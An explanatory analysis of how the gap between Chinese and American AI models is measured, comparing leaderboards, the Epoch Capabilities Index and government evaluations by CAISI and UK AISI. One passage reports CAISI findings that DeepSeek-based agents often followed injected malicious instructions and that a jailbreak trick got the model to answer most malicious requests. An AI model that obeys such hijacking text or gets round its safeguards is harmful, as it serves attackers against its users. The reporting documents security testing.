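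The October figure, 2.8 per cent before rounding, is the gap between 81.1 points for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The result is less favourable to China when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of the 100 available points, about 14 per cent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

The two percentages differ because the models are near the top of the scale. As scores rise, fewer points remain to separate two models, and the score used as the base of the percentage grows. The table shows the effect if the weaker model always loses 14 per cent more points than the stronger one, as in October. Only the row for 83.4 contains real scores.

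| Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0 | 31.7 | 8.3 | 21% |
| 60.0 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 83.4 | 81.1 | 2.3 | 2.8% |
| 95.0 | 94.3 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

The gap in the last column falls from 21 per cent to less than 1 per cent, although the weaker model has not caught up at all when measured by lost points. Part of the fall from 15 to 3 per cent in 2026 could therefore have come from rising scores in both countries. Neither Mint nor ChinaTechNews gives the pairs of scores behind the earlier figures, which would be needed to work out how large that part was.

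Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. A customer with ordinary work may care only that both models succeed about four times in five. The failures matter more when a long series of steps must all go right. If a job had ten independent steps and each succeeded at the rate of the model's LiveBench score, the American model would finish it 16 per cent of the time and the Chinese model 12 per cent.

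The series also follows only the best model from each country, so one release can move it sharply, and the 3 per cent gap does not measure how many strong developers China has. V4.1 Flash was the top Chinese model on LiveBench but ranked sixth in the world, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent and the AI Index's 2.7 per cent together. Bloomberg's figure is a share of points earned on a test, while the AI Index's is a share of a rating whose zero is arbitrary, but readers could easily take them as two measurements of the same gap.

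### Chinese ranking sites

China has ranking sites of its own. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs OpenCompass. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute with government support, runs FlagEval. CLUE, a group that began by building tests of how well models understand Chinese, runs SuperCLUE. All three have included American models alongside Chinese ones, so Chinese officials can compare them without depending on American sites.

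The Chinese sites have not always ranked domestic models first. SuperCLUE tests models mainly in Chinese, which should help Chinese developers, yet OpenAI's models generally had the highest overall scores in its reports from 2024 and 2025. A Chinese group has little reason to exaggerate an American lead, so these results are stronger evidence of one than the same ranking on an American site would be. But they are too old to establish how the two countries compared in late 2026.

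Language is the most likely reason for Chinese and American sites to disagree. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable to leading foreign ones in basic abilities and could have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. He also saw weaknesses in more demanding reasoning and tool use. If he is right, a ranking based on Chinese conversation will show a smaller American lead than one based on difficult agent tasks, even if both sites test fairly.

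## Independent indices and the measurement of lag in months

Ranking sites disagree partly because each tests a particular mix of tasks and languages. An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on any one mix, but it needs a sensible way to combine them. Counting wins is not enough, because it treats easy and hard benchmarks alike and ignores the size of each win. For example, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

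### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of the five authors, so the index is not entirely independent of the companies it covers, but the researchers published their code for others to check.

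They predict a model's score on a benchmark with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises or falls on either side of that point.

The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitting process started with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark. It then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

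About four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. The method still works because the benchmarks have models in common. If one model was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, a third model tested on both kinds allows the two to be compared. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, since few models have scored well on them.

As with Arena's ratings, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to choose scores for two models, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

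Slopes help explain why the same two models can score close together on one benchmark and far apart on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 extra ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. The table shows the equation's predicted scores for two models 8 ECI points apart, first near the benchmarks' difficulty and then far above it.

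| ECI of the two models | Expected scores on WeirdML | Expected scores on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 142 and 150 | 43% and 59% | 33% and 72% |
| 166 and 174 | 84% and 91% | 99% and nearly 100% |

The gap in capability is the same in every cell, but the gap in scores ranges from about 40 percentage points to 1.

Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the average of that range and a 90 per cent credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their scores, so the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent, because a score near 0 or 100 is a poor measure of a model's capability.

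The index's main weakness is that it reduces many skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Because the method uses each benchmark's overall score rather than the answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight.

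Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits this problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Training aimed at benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it. If so, the index understates the American lead, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

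### Seven months and four months

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The lag was this long partly because GPT-4 was unusually hard to surpass. According to Epoch AI, it topped the index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI's American competitors also trailed GPT-4 for most of that year.

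The estimate of four months for open-weight models covers January to May 2026. Epoch AI used a more lenient rule for this estimate, so the three-month difference between the two figures does not show that China has gained three months. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each one. If an open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have a higher ECI score than the earlier leader, the average lag would have been six months.

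Epoch AI changed its rule for the Chinese estimate, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This change could explain up to two months of the three-month difference between the estimates. The Chinese estimate is also the only one that includes the year when GPT-4 ranked first.

The score gap is also more consistent with a lag of six months than one of four. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier became almost twice as fast around April 2024, and the best ECI score has since risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the average open-weight gap of 8 points equals 6.4 months of progress. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to 5.6 to 8.8 months. At the slower pace before April 2024, 8 points would have taken about a year.

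These estimates show little sign that open-weight models are catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points since 2023, slightly less than the lag it found for early 2026.

### Three ways to count DeepSeek-R1's lag

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. In the table that Epoch AI published with its seven-month estimate, R1 has an ECI of 139.33, with an interval from 136.87 to 141.20. OpenAI's o1-mini had set an American record of 136.44 on 12 September 2024. The version of the larger o1 that Epoch AI tested, which OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, then scored 142.28. R1's lag can be calculated from these scores and dates by three rules.

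| Rule | Calculation | R1's lag on its release date |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the release of the best American record that R1 had matched | From o1-mini on 12 September 2024 | 130 days, or 4.3 months |
| Time since an American model first surpassed R1's score | From o1 on 17 December 2024 | 34 days, or 1.1 months |
| Gap to the best American score, divided by the trend | (142.28 − 139.33) ÷ 15 points a year | 2.4 months |

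The answers differ because the American record rises in steps, and R1 landed almost exactly halfway between two of them, 2.9 points above o1-mini and 3.0 points below o1. Counting from o1-mini ignores the points R1 had gained beyond that model. Counting from o1 measures only how long the American frontier had been above R1's level. Dividing by the trend smooths out the steps but assumes steady progress.

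Epoch AI does not make entirely clear which rule it used to measure lag. It says it measured the time since the leading American model was last "the same or worse" than the best Chinese one. Read literally, that is the time since an American model moved ahead, which would give R1 a lag of 34 days. But Epoch AI reports a minimum lag of four months for the whole period, so it probably counted from the release of the American model that the Chinese one had matched, which gives R1 a lag of 130 days. A lag counted from when an American model moved ahead is always shorter, so it should not be compared with the seven-month average.

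Uncertainty in R1's score affects the lag calculated from the trend much more than it affects the figure of 130 days. R1 would have beaten o1-mini's score even at the bottom of its interval, so the 130-day figure is fairly robust. If o1's score was exactly right, the lag calculated from the trend could be anywhere from 0.9 months, at the top of R1's interval, to 4.3 months, at the bottom.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. OpenAI first made o1 public on 5 December, and counting from then gives a lag of 46 days instead of 34. The difference is larger for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but released four months later.

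A lag also depends on the date it is measured. By 27 May 2025, R1's lag, counted from the release of o1-mini, had grown to 257 days. The next day DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored 141.75, close enough to o1 to count as equal under Epoch AI's one-point allowance, and DeepSeek's lag fell to 162 days. Estimates made just before and just after a major release can therefore differ by three months even if both are measured correctly.

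The scores in such a calculation should all come from the same table, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds new data. In its October 2025 table, o1 scored 140.56, almost two points lower than in the later table. A reader who took o1's score from the earlier table and the updated R1's score of 141.75 from the later one would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had overtaken o1.

R1 seems to have been unusually close to the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60 in the table for Epoch AI's 2026 open-weight estimate, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 153 days earlier, whereas o1 had passed R1's level 34 days before R1's release. The best American model on Kimi K2.6's release date, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead, about twice o1's lead over R1. Each comparison uses scores from a single table, so the wider gap did not result from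 Epoch AI's recalculations. However, two releases are weak evidence of a trend, especially as the Chinese lag was probably at its smallest when R1 arrived.

### What a gap means in working time

Points on an index are hard to picture, so Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the time horizons published by METR, an American research organisation. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The researchers used about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data to fit a formula and the rest to test it. The capability estimates explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons.

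According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, the leading closed model's 8-point lead over the leading open-weight model means it can handle tasks about three times as long (2^(8/5) ≈ 3.0). On the same basis, o1's 3-point lead over R1 meant it could handle tasks about one and a half times as long.

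Converting benchmark scores to time horizons gives only a rough guide to what Chinese models can do, because it assumes that the two are related in the same way in both countries. If Chinese developers train harder for public benchmarks than American developers do, their models will have shorter time horizons than the conversion predicts. Running a Chinese model on METR's own tasks is a better test because it measures the time horizon directly.

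### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a set of evaluations, with no separate estimate of how hard each one is. When Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, the index combined ten evaluations focused on economically useful work, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. GLM-5 scored 50, 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point behind GPT-5.2.

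In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese one. The 18-point gap was six times as large as the gap nine months earlier, but Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

When the evaluations in a weighted average change, earlier and later scores are no longer comparable. The Artificial Analysis index went from ten evaluations in February to nine by the summer, and more were added in the autumn. One addition, Omniscience, measures how often a model invents facts, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do slightly worse on the new tests. The ECI is less affected by such changes because it estimates the difficulty of each new benchmark and recalculates older models' scores. For Artificial Analysis, the safest comparison over time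 uses scores for old and new models from the same version of the index.

One new evaluation is unlikely to account for the whole change. If it had a tenth of the total weight and the Chinese model trailed by 30 points on it, a gap of 3 points on the other evaluations would grow to 5.7 points overall (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30), far short of 18. Either Artificial Analysis changed much more of the index, or American models had moved ahead on many of the evaluations. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because Fable 5.2 also gained 8 points over its predecessor on the ECI, which uses a different method.

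### The disagreement of autumn 2026

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench leaderboard. In November, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 18 points, or 28 per cent of the American score of 65. The two percentages are calculated the same way, but the second is about ten times the first.

The two figures differ partly because they compare different models. Bloomberg Intelligence compared DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with the best Anthropic model on LiveBench at the time. The Artificial Analysis figure compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.2, which set its ECI record five weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence's report. Some of the growth in the gap therefore came from a new and much stronger American model.

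The gap also depends on where the models fall on each scale. Both LiveBench scores were near the top, which shrinks the percentage gap between them, while the Artificial Analysis scores of 65 and 47 left much more room for a difference.

LiveBench may also be a poor guide to how well models perform long tasks as agents. Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons from individual benchmarks, and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average every time. They had data on few models, and LiveBench's questions have changed since 2025, so this result does not show that the October figure was wrong. It is still a reason to treat a 3 per cent gap on LiveBench as evidence about short questions with known answers and not about AI capability in general.

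The third figure from that autumn was a lag of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which Tom's Hardware attributed to Epoch AI. The most likely source is Mantell and Stewart's October article in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gave the same range but covered only cybersecurity. If so, the figure does not describe general ability. Epoch AI calculates a separate ECI for cybersecurity, using many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a model's lag in cybersecurity can be larger or smaller than its overall lag.

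Tom's Hardware also reasoned that the release of Fable 5.2 had probably widened the gap of six to seven months. Whether it did depends on how the lag is measured. An 8-point jump in the American record is worth 6.4 months at the usual pace of progress, so a lag calculated from the score gap would grow by that amount at once. A lag counted from the release of the American model that China has already matched would not change that day, because the best Chinese model would still be level with the same older American model. It would grow by the extra months only if Chinese developers then took longer than usual to catch up.

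The best supported estimate of the lag in general ability in the first half of 2026 is about six months. It agrees with Epoch AI's stricter count for open-weight models, with the score gap divided by the trend, and with CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2. American developers clearly improved their best models in the autumn, which probably widened the score gap. It is much less certain how many months this added to the lag, because the LiveBench and Artificial Analysis gaps are in points rather than months.

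The warning from Tom's Hardware that the lag could reach nine months is a forecast. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind and adds the expected effect of two American restrictions. One limits Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other Asian countries. The other makes it harder to train a model on the outputs of a more capable one, a practice called distillation. Chinese developers dispute how much they rely on distillation. If they are right, tighter controls on it will slow them less than the forecast assumes.

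## Tests run by government institutes

Most of the estimates so far come from companies and private research groups. The American and British governments also test Chinese models and publish some of the results. Their institutes can arrange things that a ranking site cannot, such as access to American models with the safeguards switched off.

The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Besides testing Chinese models, CAISI has to assess how widely people use foreign AI and whether it exposes them to security flaws or foreign influence. It is also the government's main point of contact for American AI companies. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023.

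### CAISI's reports of 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

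CAISI also tested security. In a simulated environment, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results matter to a company choosing a supplier, but they are poor evidence of how far behind Chinese developers are in capability, since a very capable model can have weak safeguards.

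Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". DeepSeek did trail far behind on hacking, but not on general knowledge. In a table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40.0 per cent of the tasks on the hacking benchmark Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent and the best American model scored 90.2 per cent.

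The December report was about Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, against V3.1's 36.7 per cent. On SMT 2025, a mathematics contest, it beat GPT-5 by 1.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2 per cent, well below the older Opus 4's 66.7 per cent.

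### The DeepSeek V4 Pro report

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own earlier estimate was three to six months. CAISI itself ran the model on cloud servers, using the highest reasoning setting and otherwise following DeepSeek's recommendations.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of them were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other was a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The remaining seven included CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University, and FrontierScience, which has olympiad and research-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

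| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
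| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Estimated capability, in points | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4's hacking score is less certain than the others, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

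The last row comes from an item response model. It gives the probability that a model solves a task as

P(solves the task) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar equation, but Epoch AI fits it to overall benchmark scores. CAISI fits its version to individual tasks, so it can distinguish hard and easy questions within one benchmark. CAISI also leaves out the slope and therefore treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. It chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well.

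GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460. On the institutes' joint scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The V4 report describes the scale slightly differently, as a factor of three for every 200 points, which gives 12.5 times the odds and still about 93 per cent.

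The same lead produces a smaller gap in success rates on easy tasks. If V4 solves a task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99 per cent of the time, whereas if V4 solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61 per cent of the time.

CAISI converted the gap from points to months by placing 35 models on the scale, using 16 benchmarks, and fitting a trend line through each country's leading models. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 also performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so both methods give about the same gap. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the top American score rose by 460 points in those eight months. At that pace, the best model's odds of solving a given task doubled roughly every two months.

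### Two months or eight

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI set out to reproduce only one of DeepSeek's scores and found no fault with it. It obtained 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 90.1 DeepSeek had reported.

The longer lag comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, three tests that DeepSeek did not report. V4 scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6 on these tests. It trailed by only a point on GPQA Diamond, and it beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests.

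One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 with the well-known public benchmarks in mind, which would help it much less on held-out ones. Another is that V4 really is weaker at hacking, long programming jobs and abstract puzzles, and that DeepSeek reported tests that suited it. The hacking result suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, because those challenges come from a public platform and V4 still did badly on them.

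The result also depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight and divides each domain's share equally among its benchmarks. Across the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counts for a tenth. V4 scored lowest on these three, which together make up half the result, while each mathematics contest counts for a fifteenth.

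V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points on a plain average of the nine scores, and by 7.7 points on an average that weights domains equally. CAISI's rule is reasonable, since a third of a plain average would come from contests on which every model in the table scores at least 90 per cent. Still, other weights would probably have produced a shorter lag.

The test setup may also have lowered V4's score. In DeepSeek's table, V4 and Opus 4.6 both score slightly above 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, within a point of each other. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent and V4 scored 74. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limit. But V4's score fell by at least six points and Opus 4.6's by less than two, so either CAISI's setup suited V4 badly or DeepSeek's suited it unusually well.

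### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The institute's independence is a concern. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Lutnick, who oversees it, presented its 2025 results as proof of American dominance, and his department also administers the export controls meant to slow Chinese AI.

Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, because CAISI has not released the tasks. But the finding does not depend on PortBench, since V4 also trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the hacking challenges and by 17 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which come from a foundation outside government.

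Held-out tests may slightly favour American models for another reason, though this advantage has not been demonstrated. CAISI can run an open-weight Chinese model on servers it controls, but it normally sends the questions for a closed American model to the developer's servers. CAISI notes that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may have reached a limited number of third parties.

CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped a test after seeing V4 do well on it. The choice of benchmarks could still be biased, because CAISI already knew from its 2025 reports that Chinese models tended to do badly at hacking. But a national security body has good reasons to test hacking anyway.

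CAISI has also published results that did not suit the administration. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in its V4 report the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 put the overall Chinese lag at six months, down from eight for V4.

The cost comparison, however, covers only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. CAISI compared the two models' costs only on tasks that both solved, and V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These figures help a customer choose between two cheap models, but they do not show how much a customer would save by switching from a leading American model to V4.

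UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a very different impression of V4's price because it compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model with similar hacking ability. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarise CAISI's result as a gap that widens over time, while The Decoder points out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant. The scales may explain part of this difference, because the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100 and CAISI's scale has no upper limit. When scaling01 converted Artificial Analysis scores into Epoch AI's unbounded scale, correcting for the limits at 0 and 100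 reduced the average error by 37 per cent. CAISI's shorter lag for GLM-5.2 is also a reason not to assume that the gap will keep widening.

### Britain's estimate for hacking

Britain is a US ally but not one of the two rivals, so its results are a useful check on CAISI's. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. It had estimated the lag at six to ten months in internal tests of models from January to September 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier estimate of four to eight months, based on outside data and not specific to hacking.

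The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 require technical knowledge but little security experience, and the hardest eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every difficulty level. With only eight tasks at the hardest level, though, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score. UK AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

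The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of a 32-step attack and then stalled. UK AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The institute considers these tests weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. In *Import AI 465*, Clark sees the difference as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

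The two institutes' findings on V4 differ less than their headline figures do. UK AISI found that V4 performed about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, reading the same results, places V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which CAISI judged comparable to V4 overall. V4 did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when Anthropic released it. A lag of five to eight months is therefore consistent with most of the evidence from both governments.

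UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them. It also warns that a lag measured in retrospect cannot predict how long the next step will take. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those advances.

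### Kimi K3 across the sources

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days readers could compare almost every kind of public source on it. Kimi K3 came first on an Arena web-development leaderboard, with 1,678 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. scaling01 used Epoch AI's method to calculate a provisional capability score from the results then available. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores from the British and American hacking test.

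| Source | What it measured | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 35 benchmarks | Ahead of Fable 5 on 12 | Fable 5 not beaten on 23 |
| Arena | Votes on web pages that models built | 1,678 points, first place | Fable 5: 1,634 points |
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted average of evaluations | Third place | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the top two |
| scaling01 | General capability on Epoch AI's scale | 155.5, provisional | Fable 5: 160 |
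| UK AISI and CAISI | Attacks on a browser engine | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI | A 32-step network attack | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

Moonshot's own selection of benchmarks for Kimi K3 leaves out the fields in which the model was weakest. scaling01 sorted the 35 benchmarks into 12 on agent tasks, 12 on vision, eight on coding and three on knowledge and reasoning. None covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. The test setup also helped the model's scores. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. He guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the best closed models, and at least four.

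Kimi K3's first place on Arena's list was a real but narrow result. Its 44-point lead over Fable 5 means voters would prefer its web page about 56 per cent of the time. Voters judged pages they could look at and try out, which rewards design as much as engineering.

The Artificial Analysis index also favours Kimi K3, because agent tasks and short coding problems, where the model is strong, make up 58 per cent of the index's weight by scaling01's count. He estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's scale. He used the same rule for both estimates, so the choice of index alone roughly tripled the lag.

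The government test was the least favourable to Kimi K3. It covered only hacking, and the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models in that field, which they tested without safeguards. Shen (2026) observed in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name those models. Readers therefore cannot look up the models' release dates and use the gap between 32.2 and 76.2 per cent to estimate how far behind Kimi K3 is in time.

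Those two percentages also don't show the most important difference, which is how often the models reached the final stage of an ExploitBench attack. At that stage, called arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached it in 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20. Kimi K3's 32.2 per cent came entirely from credit for earlier stages.

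The two best American models completed the simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds once in ten could have a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The average number of steps completed is firmer evidence of a gap because every attempt contributes to it. The network had no active defenders, so models from either country might do worse against a protected company.

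The Decoder offers another explanation for the weak hacking result. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable 5. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain plenty of programming but few attacks, and Kimi K3 could have copied the programming skill without the hacking skill. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot put little effort into hacking, which none of its 35 benchmarks covers.

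### Tests after the release of the weights

At the time of the joint test, Kimi K3 could not yet be downloaded and was hosted by Moonshot. This limited the test, probably in part because sending private tasks to a Chinese company's servers would reveal them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot later released the full weights under a restrictive licence. That removed the obstacle, and UK AISI had already said it would run its standard hacking tests on the model once the weights were out.

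*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security firm Irregular, describes a set of long simulated attacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. This suggests that Kimi K3 reached its first success several months after closed models did, but Irregular found that the best closed models were still clearly more reliable on the hardest tasks.

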